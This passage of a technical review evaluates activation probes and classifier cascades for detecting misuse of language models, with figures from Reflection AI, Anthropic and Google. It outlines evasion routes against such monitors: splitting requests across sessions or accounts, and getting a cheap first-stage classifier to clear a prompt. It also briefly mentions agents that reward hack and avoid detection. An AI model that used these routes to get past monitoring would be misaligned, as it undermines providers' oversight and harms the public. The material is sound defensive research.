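Alfano and colleagues had far more data. Their Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI published in November 2026, is the recurrent probe from the earlier comparison of long agent sessions. They trained it on 1,041,072 labelled chunks, about 234,000 of which were harmful. Each chunk is a part of a session that contains one request, action or explanation.

One language model read the whole session and divided it into chunks. To label each chunk, a judge model then answered a fixed set of branching policy questions about it, using the conversation up to that point. When its answer was uncertain, the judge went on to more specific questions or followed both branches, and it labelled the chunk only if every branch led to the same verdict. The probe still processed unlabelled chunks as context, but the training loss excluded them.

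The judge took earlier turns into account, so it could label a chunk harmful even if the chunk would look acceptable alone. In one test session, a user described destroying a company's billing records as a routine step in shutting down an account. The Iris probe flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out, while Kimi K3, the language model Alfano and colleagues used as a text monitor, flagged neither.

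The labels also separate a harmful request from a harmless reply. If a user asks for an attack and the model refuses, a label for the whole exchange marks the refusal as harmful too. With separate labels, the probe can learn to lower its score when the refusal begins.

### A memory that updates at every token

The Iris probe first compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 features. This step contains about 328,000 of the probe's 350,000 parameters. The features fₜ then update a memory mₜ of 128 numbers through a minGRU, a simplified recurrent network:

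gₜ = σ(A fₜ + a)

mₜ = (1 − gₜ) × mₜ₋₁ + gₜ × (B fₜ + c)

sₜ = w · mₜ + b

The multiplications in the second line are entry by entry. Training sets the matrices A and B, the vectors a, c and w, and the constant b. Each entry of the memory is an exponential moving average, like the one in the EMA probe, except that the current token determines how much of the old value to replace. An entry of gₜ close to 0 leaves the matching entry of the memory almost unchanged, while a value close to 1 overwrites that entry with new information.

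The formula allows the probe to track the target of a request in one entry and the current topic in another, but it is unknown whether the probe does this. The formula also avoids the dilution that affects attention probes. Since gₜ depends only on the current token's features, a token can change the memory as much after 200,000 tokens as after 200.

Small updates from harmless tokens can still erase an early clue. An entry keeps at least half of its value over 19,200 tokens, the median length of a test session, only if gₜ averages about 0.004% or less. However, the language model's activations may bring the clue back when a later turn refers to it.

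The probe does not need chunk boundaries in deployment. For the tests, Alfano and colleagues took the highest token score in each labelled chunk. They used one threshold for user requests and another for the model's reasoning, answers and tool calls. They set both so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions.

### What the memory adds

At this setting, the Iris probe caught 93.1% of the 25,004 harmful chunks in the test set, and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The table compares them with five other probe designs and two more language models. The "full attention" probe determines separately for each token which earlier tokens to attend to, while the ordinary attention probe uses the same learned vector throughout.

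| Monitor | Chunk FNR | Chunk FPR | Partial AUROC, chunks | Partial AUROC, sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (minGRU) | 6.9% | 10.83% | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Mamba-2, another recurrent design | 6.7% | 12.05% | 0.878 | 0.947 |
| Attention to recent tokens plus minGRU | 5.8% | 13.16% | 0.875 | 0.949 |
| Full attention | 4.5% | 16.01% | 0.871 | 0.951 |
| Separate score for each token | 16.7% | 8.74% | 0.835 | 0.939 |
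| Attention probe | 11.6% | 16.73% | 0.786 | 0.930 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.3% | 7.21% | 0.781 | 0.910 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.0% | 3.47% | 0.769 | 0.886 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39.4% | 5.11% | 0.756 | 0.910 |

The Iris probe also flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi K3, so the miss rates alone overstate its lead. The probe is still well ahead on partial AUROC (0.884 against 0.781), which compares the two at equal false-alarm rates of up to 10%.

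Some of this lead probably comes from the labels. The probe was trained on about a million verdicts from the same judge that labelled the test set, while Kimi K3 was given the policy as instructions and had one call per chunk. Kimi K3 detected 84.9% of harmful requests but only 67.5% of harmful assistance from the monitored model. The Iris probe detected 94.7% and 92.4%, respectively.

The first four probes in the table have nearly the same partial AUROC, so the evidence does not favour the minGRU over other ways of using earlier tokens. It does favour using earlier tokens in some way, because the probe that scores each token separately has a lower partial AUROC than all four. That probe still caught 83% of harmful chunks without any memory of its own, which suggests that the activations already carry much of the context that the judge considered.

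The minGRU has a clearer advantage in computation. Full attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so the number of operations per token rises with length, while the Iris probe's stays the same. By the formulas that Alfano and colleagues give, full attention needs about 15 times as many operations as the Iris probe for a session of 19,200 tokens, and about 150 times as many for one of 200,000. The 0.6% loss of output described earlier applies to the Iris probe on an additional GPU.

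The labels mattered more than the architecture. Alfano and colleagues trained the same minGRU design once with chunk labels and once with a single label for each session. With chunk labels, partial AUROC was 0.900 on requests and 0.863 on the model's assistance. With session labels, it fell to 0.641 and 0.614, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The probe trained on session labels was slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm, 0.958 against 0.947. The pattern held at all three learning rates they tried. A developer who only wants to flag sessions for later review may not need chunk labels, but a probe has to learn where the harm is in order to stop a harmful answer without also blocking the harmless ones around it.

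### False alarms around a harmful request

In harmful sessions, the Iris probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks the judge had labeled harmless, compared with 0.80% of the chunks in entirely harmless sessions. Alfano and colleagues inspected the flagged chunks from the harmful sessions, and many appeared to contain harm that the judge had missed, so some of the apparent false alarms may be correct.

Another possible cause is that the score stays high after a harmful request has passed. This would affect the ordinary attention probe most, because a token that received a large weight never stops affecting its running average. That probe did flag a larger share of harmless chunks (16.73%) than any of the other eight monitors, but it also missed more harmful chunks than most of the other probes.

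### Why chunk and prompt miss rates differ

The Iris probe's chunk FNR of 6.9% isn't directly comparable to the rolling attention probe's 3.03% on Gemini's long prompts, because the first is calculated over chunks and the second over whole prompts. Each long Gemini attack contains one harmful request. Harmful sessions in the Reflection AI test contain nearly nine harmful chunks on average, and each counts separately in the chunk FNR, but a session counts as caught if any chunk in it triggers a flag.

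The Iris probe missed 6.9% of chunks and 5.9% of sessions. Its misses must be concentrated in certain sessions, because if they were independent, it would almost never miss all nine chunks in a session. Kimi K3 missed 27.3% of chunks but only 7.4% of sessions. The probe's large lead on chunks therefore shrinks to 1.5 percentage points on sessions, which could be chance. With the stricter thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe missed 19.8% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 missed 35.1%.

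A chunk rate also gives more weight to sessions with many harmful chunks, so one session with 50 of them counts as much as 50 sessions with one each. Converting a chunk rate into a session rate therefore requires the results for each session. Even a session rate is not comparable with a prompt rate if sessions offer several chances to detect the harm.

The result of another of the company's tests also depends on the unit counted. An outside red-teaming system had made 15,507 attacks on Beam, covering 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and 1,282 of them (8.27%) had succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed these successful attacks with the probe running. The probe flagged 1,171 of them before the answer began and 24 more during the answer. It missed the other 87, which were 6.8% of the successful attacks and 0.56% of all attempts. It missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 behaviours,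 compared with 77 behaviours that had at least one successful attack without the probe. The attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so the test did not measure how well the probe resists attackers who adapt to it.

### Other probes for agent sessions

Alfano and colleagues list two related designs that also do more than take a plain average. Kelp, from 2025, uses a similar recurrent memory, while an OpenAI probe from November 2026 combines attention weights with a decay. Both are trained on labels for whole turns.

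Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, published probes that monitor Kimi K3 for cyber misuse in October 2026. According to Alfano and colleagues, Goodfire describes how the probes run inside the software that serves the model but has not openly released that software.

A month earlier, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) had applied probes to reward hacking, another problem that can develop over an agent session. An agent that reward hacks games a task instead of solving it, for example by copying a solution from memory when told to work it out. The researchers compared average activations on simple synthetic code examples and found a direction associated with cheating and avoiding detection. Probes for this direction caught cases that monitors reading the agent's written reasoning had missed.

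This supports the idea that activations can reveal agent behaviour that isn't plain from the agent's text. It is weaker evidence for misuse detection, because the harm comes from the model's own conduct and not from the user's request. Reward hacking also occurred in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, so most flags would be correct even with many false alarms. Misuse is far rarer, so with the same rate of false alarms, most flags would be wrong.

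### Flagging a session in time

A session-level miss rate does not show whether the flag came early enough to prevent harm. In the Reflection AI test, the Iris probe first flagged 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful sessions (56%) during the first harmful chunk. It first flagged 795 (28%) later and never flagged 168. In the remaining 279, it flagged a chunk before the first one labelled harmful. These early flags count as successes, although they may have been false alarms.

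Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, propose a stricter measure. They count a detection only if the first flag falls within a "harm window", which begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In their example, the agent finishes stealing passwords at message 68. A flag at message 25, where the agent commits to a harmful step, counts. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would be too late.

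The benchmark contains about 6,200 sessions, including some in which a user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, all of which read text instead of activations. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the split-up goals, but every monitor did poorly at placing its first flag within the window, whose median length was ten messages. The thresholds allowed flags on up to 10% of harmless sessions, compared with the 0.1% that Anthropic used for its classifiers. A stricter threshold could only delay the first flag or prevent it.

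### Misuse spread over separate sessions

A user can also split a harmful project over separate sessions. Neither the language model nor the probe then carries over activations from earlier sessions. If one part of the project is identical to a request that harmless users send, the probe gives both the same score. Aggregation rules and recurrent memory cannot change this, because they work within a single context. Lowering the threshold enough to flag that part would also flag the harmless users.

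In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much this separation helps an attacker. They gave nine language models the parts of two harmful projects in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. An attempt counted as successful if the models produced at least half of the components on a checklist. The success rate rose from 18.7% for single prompts to 26% for conversations and 37.4% for separate sessions. It did not rise meaningfully for every model, and two projects are too few to show how common the effect is in other kinds of misuse.

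Detecting such projects requires a record that outlasts the session. Isak and Dressman keep one for each user. In every session, their system notes which capabilities on an expert-written list the model has supplied, such as a login form or code for sending email, and adds them to that user's record. The system flags the user when the record contains a set fraction of the capabilities needed for one type of attack.

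This applies the same maximum rule to each capability across sessions, so harmless sessions cannot dilute the record and repeating a request does not change it. By contrast, a detector that carried a compressed summary from session to session became less accurate when harmless sessions surrounded the attack.

The record also shares the maximum rule's weakness, because its items never expire. Suppose an attack needs four components, and each of a web developer's ordinary sessions has a 1% chance of supplying each component, independently of the others. After 100 sessions, the developer has a 16% chance of having collected all four, and after 500 sessions, a 97% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why such a system would need to account for how long a customer has used the service.

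To fill in a record like Magnet's, a developer would need a separate probe for each capability, including those with mostly legitimate uses. Storing a misuse probe's scores for each user would not be enough, because the probe learns to give harmless-looking requests low scores, and a list of low scores does not show whether the requests combine into something harmful.

Any such record also depends on knowing which sessions belong to the same person. Isak and Dressman assume that an attacker uses one account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for groups of related harmful requests across independent conversations, and found that attacks split across conversations could often evade it. The attackers in that benchmark could also use weaker models for part of the work, which would keep some requests out of the provider's records.

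*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attackers who spread requests over accounts that the provider can link only through imperfect clues, such as similar requests, timing and network routes. If the provider fails to link an attacker's accounts, the attack can get through. If it links unrelated customers, their harmless requests can look like parts of an attack. Detection can work with few false blocks when legitimate requests keep coming from recognisable groups of accounts and attacks come from new ones. If legitimate requests also come from new groups that look the same as the attackers', the provider has to treat both alike, so stronger protection necessarily blocks more legitimate users.

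## How deployed systems act on a probe's score

A deployed system uses a probe's score to decide whether to let a request through, refuse it, record it for review or pass it to a slower but better classifier. How the system makes that choice affects the number of successful attacks as much as the probe's error rates do.

### One request through a live system

Suppose a user tries the codebase attack described earlier, which splits a harmful question into fragments for the model to reassemble. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini run only on the user's input. The system can therefore compare the score with its threshold before the model starts responding, but the score may be low for this prompt.

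*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) describes an Anthropic system that keeps scoring tokens while Claude writes. The moving average of these scores rises as the answer starts to reassemble the question. If the average crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate text classifier, combines the probe's score with the classifier's, and stops the answer if the combined score is too high.

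*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* (Cunningham et al.) points out that a separate classifier, unlike the probe, needs at least one pass of its own. A system that escalates only some requests to one therefore adds a delay only for the users who sent those requests.

A system can respond to a flag without refusing. In a post on its safeguards, Anthropic describes "response steering", in which the system responds to a suspected attempt to generate spam or malware by adding instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a conversation. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, trigger, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. A harmless user is better off with a weaker model's answer than with none, so a provider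 with such a fallback can set a lower threshold.

Blocking and logging can also fail while the classifier works. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both for the contractor chats, so flagged chats reached no reviewer. Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over the human turns from the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. When blocking and logging are both off, the system misses every attack, whatever FNR the classifier had in testing.

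### What the developers have disclosed

Google has published little about the probes it uses in its live system. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of cyber-misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, but they do not give the deployed probes' design, threshold or flag rate. Their test results therefore can't be taken as the error rates of Google's service.

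Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ran their finished system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In shadow mode, a classifier scores live traffic and the provider records its verdicts without acting on them. This measures how many requests the system would refuse, but not how attackers would change their behaviour if it started blocking them.

Anthropic added probes for cyber misuse in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. Fortune (2026) reported that the probes monitor the model's internal activity as it generates responses, and that Anthropic was expanding its ability to block traffic it identifies as malicious. Cyber Security News reported six new probes.

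Anthropic accepted more false alarms for Fable 5 than for earlier models by enlarging its "safety margin", the harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks as a precaution. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* explains the filters using Anthropic's two papers on its classifiers, but Fable 5's trigger rate of up to 5% is not comparable to the 0.05% of queries that the shadow system flagged. Fable 5's rate counts sessions, which can contain many queries, and covers cybersecurity as well as other subjects.

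In July 2026 Anthropic added a classifier targeting the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That rate covers one known attack, and an attacker who knows it is blocked will try another.

By September, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 raised fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 had at launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). They still triggered more often than Claude Opus 5's, and Anthropic expected them to keep blocking some harmless work. These comparisons cover whole sets of safeguards, so they don't show what the probes contribute.

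OpenAI has described a two-tier system for biology. Cunningham and colleagues quote its description of the first tier as a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content relates to biology. Only content that does goes to a second classifier, which uses more compute and checks for harm. The first tier passes on a student's homework question as well as a weapons request, so the system uses a lot of compute on a service with many biologists. The dangerous errors occur when the first tier misses a harmful request that conceals its subject, for example behind a riddle or code words. Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts instead.

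### Cascades with one threshold or two

The simplest cascade has a single escalation threshold. If the probe's score is below it, the system treats the request as harmless. If the score is above it, the second classifier decides. Cunningham and colleagues give the cost per request as

C = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the probe, C₂ the cost of the second classifier and f the share of harmless requests that the probe escalates. They leave harmful requests out because these make up so little of real traffic. With a probe that costs 0.1% as much as the guarded model, a second classifier that costs as much as the model itself, and 5% of requests escalated, the total is 5.1%. In their tests, an EMA probe as the first stage cut the cost of the largest classifier more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection.

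The formula is accurate only if escalated requests are of average length. Suppose 1% of requests contain 900,000 tokens each and the rest contain 2,000. The long requests then make up 82% of all tokens. In the Gemini study, the EMA probe flagged about 1% of harmless short prompts and 13.55% of harmless long ones. If the first stage escalated harmless requests at those rates, it would escalate 1.1% of requests but 11% of tokens, and the second classifier would cost about ten times as much as an estimate based on the share of requests.

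With two thresholds, the probe can also flag a request without a language model checking it. Kramár and colleagues use this design for Gemini. Their system clears requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and uses a language model to judge the rest, where the probe's score is inconclusive.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every case to the language model. They then move cases to the probe from both ends of its score range, clearing those with the lowest scores and flagging those with the highest. For each case, they calculate how much the weighted error changes when the probe's decision replaces the language model's. The change can be negative because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. At each step, they extend whichever end adds the least error per call saved. Since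 a change at one end does not affect cases at the other, this procedure gives the lowest weighted error for each number of language model calls.

A provider could achieve a cost between those of two of these settings by choosing randomly between them for each request. Kramár and colleagues warn against this because attackers can repeat a request until it gets through. If the random choice let an attack through half the time, ten tries would have a 99.9% chance of at least one success. Achieving the lowest error never requires randomising.

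### How misses add up

In a cascade with one threshold, an attack gets through if the probe clears it, or if the probe escalates it and the second classifier clears it. Let m be the share of harmful cases that the probe clears, and k the share of escalated harmful cases that the second classifier clears. The miss rate of the system is

FNR = m + (1 − m) × k

With a perfect second classifier (k = 0), the system's FNR is still m, because the second classifier never receives the requests that the probe misses.

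The table applies the formula to prompts of more than 900,000 tokens, using the miss rates from the Gemini study. The calculations use the published flagging thresholds as escalation thresholds and assume that the classifiers' errors are independent. Kramár and colleagues did not test these combinations separately on long prompts.

| First stage | Perfect second classifier | Gemini 2.5 Flash second | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite second |
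|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.1% | 55.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 8.9% | 56.8% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 88.6% | 94.6% |

The attention probe passes 88 out of 100 long attacks as harmless without sending them to Flash, so replacing Flash with a perfect classifier would catch less than one more attack per 100. An operator would normally set a lower threshold for escalation than for refusal, which would reduce these first-stage misses. In Anthropic's first cascade, which did not yet use probes, Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks in internal red-teaming data, and this escalated about 10% of traffic.

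The last column shows the opposite failure, in which the probe catches an attack but the text classifier misses it. Text classifiers can also miss a harmful passage in a long prompt, as *LongGuard* found for most of the guardrail models it tested. The rolling attention probe alone catches 97% of the long attacks, but when Flash Lite makes the final decision, it clears more than half of those, so the cascade misses 57% of the long attacks.

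An upper threshold limits this damage. If a is the share of harmful cases that score below the lower threshold, and b the share between the two, the miss rate becomes

FNR = a + b × k

Suppose that 3 of the 100 long attacks score below the lower threshold, 30 score between the two thresholds and 67 score above the upper one. With Flash Lite, the system misses the first 3 and about 17 of the 30, for an FNR of about 20% instead of 57%. However, the language model can no longer correct false alarms that score above the upper threshold.

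The first stage also gives attackers an easier target. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if an attacker can get a weak classifier to rate a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the strong classifier will never check it. A probe that does well on a fixed collection of attacks may still be vulnerable to this, because those attacks were not designed to defeat it.

A search of stored transcripts can fail in the same way. Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, starting with a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The search missed a set of relevant transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then used a deliberately broad first stage on 481 million transcripts, which passed 9.2 million (1.9%)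 to Claude for review. This scan found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

### Why a weaker classifier can improve a stronger one

If a system refuses a request only when both a probe and a second classifier flag it, adding the probe cannot catch attacks that the second classifier would have missed. It can still remove false alarms.

The rolling attention probe flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts, and Flash flagged 0.7%. A cascade that refuses a prompt only when both flag it would refuse about 0.009% of these prompts if their errors were independent, but 0.7% if the probe also flagged every prompt that Flash did. In the independent case, an operator who can adjust a classifier's threshold could lower it to catch more attacks without exceeding the original false-alarm rate.

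For the same two classifiers, however, the miss rate rises when they miss different attacks. The cascade misses 6.1% of attacks if Flash would also miss every attack that the probe misses, and 9.1% if the two miss entirely different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found a net benefit at low escalation thresholds, where the combined system sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, because the first stage then removes many more false alarms than true detections.

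When classifiers make different errors, averaging their scores helps on attacks too, because a high score from one can offset a mistakenly low score from another. If two scores are equally noisy and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the noise variance by (1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore removes only 5% of the variance at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 25% at 0.5.

In the Anthropic tests, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all had learned from the same kind of data. A weighted average of the scores from the probe and a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a more expensive combination of two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on the same test set, so the result somewhat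 overstates the benefit, but equal weights did nearly as well.

### Anthropic's production figures

The system that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic combines a cascade with averaging. A linear probe, trained with the smoothed and weighted loss described earlier, monitors every exchange. For escalated exchanges, the final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

where both terms are raw scores before the sigmoid. Suppose the system escalates anything above −1 and refuses anything with a final score above 0. If the probe gives an attack +4 and the text classifier gives it −2, the final score is +1.3, so the probe's confidence corrects the classifier's mistake. If the probe gives another attack −3, the system never asks the text classifier. That classifier might have scored it at +8, which would have brought the final score to +1.95 and stopped the attack. The thresholds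 and scores here are invented, but no choice of weights can rescue an exchange that the probe does not escalate.

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 98% of the refusals would still be false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the system with three earlier ones. They report its compute use relative to their version of the previous generation, which used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs.

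| System | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities / red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 |

The new system uses less compute because the probe replaces a text classifier that had to process all traffic. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the second stage handled about 10% of traffic and used about 23% of the compute, or 6.4 points on the table's scale. At that rate, handling 5.5% of traffic would take 3.5 points, which is the new system's entire total. Anthropic puts the new system's additional compute at about 1% of that needed to run Claude itself, down from 23.7% for the original system.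 This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

The probe does not explain the fall in refusals. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but a later version of the original design already had a rate of 0.073%. The two systems that came after that version, both without a probe, refused less often than the system with a probe.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.0005%. This percentage is not an FNR, because its denominator includes every query the red-teamers submitted, even those that Claude refused or answered uselessly, rather than only harmful cases.

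The numerator counts high-risk vulnerabilities rather than missed requests. A high-risk vulnerability is a method of attack that gets answers to more than five of eight set questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high on a grading rubric as the answer of a model without safeguards. A method that extracts detailed answers to only five questions does not count, even though the classifiers missed all five. A method that does count may work repeatedly. If an attacker found one after 198,000 attempts and used it for 1,000 further requests, all of which got through, the FNR on those 1,000 requests would be 100%.

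Finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts also does not establish that the new system is more robust than the others. At the rate found for separate input and output classifiers, that many attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for the cascade of two text classifiers, they would turn up one or none about half the time. The red-teaming programmes also differed in their questions, their rewards and the Claude model under attack.

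No participant found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Participants in the bounty programme for the cascade of two text classifiers didn't find one either, but experts outside that programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Google's cascade

Kramár and colleagues combined their rolling attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the weighted average of error rates that they use to rank classifiers, the probe alone scored 2.64% and Flash alone scored 2.04%. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much to run.

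This result depends on which cases the system sends to Flash. If it sent a random 8%, its expected error would be 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or 2.59%, hardly better than the probe alone. The cascade does better because it sends Flash the cases near the probe's decision boundary and uses the probe's result for the rest. Sending more than the optimal share of cases to Flash increased the error. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level.

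The share of cases that the best setting sends to Flash is 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix. If cost is proportional to the number of cases sent, 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and 3% about a thirty-third. The figure of a fiftieth corresponds to 2%, and may describe a cheaper setting that already beats Flash rather than the one with the lowest error.

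Most settings have overlapping error bars, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution in ranking them. They also swept the thresholds on test data, which gives the best setting a small advantage. The evidence is therefore stronger for a large saving than for greater accuracy.

The weighted average also gives little weight to misses on long prompts. Flash missed twice as many of the long attacks as the rolling attention probe, so the cascade may perform better on long prompts if it relies on the probe more often. This would also save the most money on long prompts, because a text classifier has to process a million-token prompt from the beginning.

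### Letting the model assess its own conversation

A language model can avoid that repeated processing by assessing a conversation it has just had. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

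The method reuses the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that the model's attention uses when producing new tokens, so the only new computation is for the instruction and the few tokens of the assessment. Like the suffix probe described earlier, it appends a question, but the model writes out its judgement and no separate classifier needs training. It takes more compute than a probe that only reads existing activations, but the written assessment gives a reviewer much more information than a number.

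Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at an FPR of 1%. The share of actual misuse it misses may differ from 22%, because the stronger classifier can also make mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them with no false alarms. Self-assessment flags 624 of those 800 and could flag any number of the other 200, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. If the stronger classifier also flagged some harmless conversations, self-assessment would be right not to flag them.

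A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for automatic refusals on most services. It is about 20 times the share of traffic that the production cascade flags. That rate is more workable for review after the response, where the priority score can determine which conversations people read first. Such a review cannot stop the response, but it could inform what the provider does next.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. It runs even on conversations that the probe cleared, so it can find some of the attacks that never reached the second classifier. But it relies on the same model that the attacker tried to manipulate, and the attacker's text is still in the context. In a very long conversation, the model also has to find the harmful passage through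 attention, so harmless text could dilute the evidence there too.

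## How far test error rates carry over to live traffic

A probe's miss rate on live traffic can differ from the rate measured on a test set, because longer text, unfamiliar subjects, reworded requests or an update to the language model can shift its scores relative to the threshold. The provider may not notice the change, because it rarely learns about the attacks the probe missed.

### The same threshold on longer text

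How length affects the score of harmless text depends on the aggregation rule. Rules that take a maximum tend to score harmless text higher as it gets longer, because there are more chances for a stray high score, while averaging gives fewer long harmless prompts an extreme score. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the EMA probe flagged harmless long prompts about 13 times as often as ordinary short ones at the same threshold, whereas the mean probe flagged the long prompts only about half as often as the short ones.

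A high miss rate on long prompts can have two causes. If long attacks no longer score higher than harmless long prompts, the probe ranks them poorly and no threshold will help. If they still score higher but all the scores have shifted, only the calibration is wrong, and a new threshold for long prompts would fix it. The AUROC on long prompts would show which cause applies because it depends only on the ranking, but Kramár and colleagues report AUROC only for short public classification tasks.

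Their error rates do set limits on it. If a probe flags a share a of harmless prompts and catches a share t of attacks, then

t(1 − a) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − a(1 − t)

Every caught attack scores above every unflagged harmless prompt, which gives the lower limit. Every missed attack scores below every flagged harmless prompt, which gives the upper limit. The table applies the formula to the published results for long prompts.

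| Probe | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught | Possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 0.87% | 0.01 to 0.995 |
| Attention | 0.0% | 12.12% | 0.12 to 1.00 |
| EMA | 13.55% | 98.27% | 0.85 to 0.998 |
| Rolling attention | 1.23% | 96.97% | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 43.97% | 100% | 0.56 to 1.00 |

The rolling attention probe must rank long prompts well. The attention probe's results are compatible with any ranking from perfect to much worse than guessing, so its 88% miss rate could be entirely a calibration failure. In the earlier toy example, the attention probe gave the million-token attack −2.4 and would give a purely harmless text −3, so a threshold of −2.7 would separate them. The mean probe's scores for the two differ by only 0.0016, which ordinary variation between prompts would easily hide.

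At the stricter threshold, the MultiMax probe flagged 3.82% of harmless long prompts and caught 97.84% of attacks, which gives a second point on the ROC curve. If both points come from the same trained probe, its AUROC is at least 0.95, and most of its 44% false-alarm rate is due to calibration.

A provider can correct calibration without any long attacks by taking recent long prompts and choosing the threshold that flags, say, 0.1% of them. A few of these prompts will be attacks, but if one request in 100,000 is harmful, attacks can make up at most about 1% of those above the threshold. This method sets the false-alarm rate, but measuring the miss rate at the new threshold still requires known attacks.

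### Reference examples of the same length

Ronchetti tested a related remedy on kNNGuard, the activation-based classifier that did worse on longer prompts. kNNGuard has no trained weights. It stores the last-token activations of 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts, finds the 13 stored examples closest to a new prompt, and classifies the prompt by a vote weighted toward the closer ones. It repeats this at nine layers and combines the results. A second branch does the same with text embeddings, vectors produced by a separate, small language model.

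No stored example was longer than 256 tokens. Last-token activations change systematically with length, so a long prompt's activation is far from those of all the stored examples, and distance becomes a weaker indicator of whether the prompt is harmful. Ronchetti added a second set of examples longer than 512 tokens and used it for every prompt of more than 256 tokens. The table gives the AUROC on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, averaged over two models of about 4 billion parameters each.

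| Stored examples | Activations only | Combined with text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Short only | 0.554 | 0.721 |
| Short and long in one set | 0.672 | 0.876 |
| Separate set for longer prompts | 0.722 | 0.886 |
| Separate set, with scores taken every 256 tokens | 0.828 | 0.853 |

Mixing short and long examples in one set lowered the combined AUROC on short prompts, from 0.810 to 0.791 for one model and from 0.746 to 0.700 for the other. Separate sets avoided this because short prompts still used the short examples. In the last row, the system averages the two highest-scoring positions instead of relying on the final token. This scored 0.828, slightly better than the 0.815 from taking the single highest. The combined score is lower in that row partly because Ronchetti also changed the embedding model.

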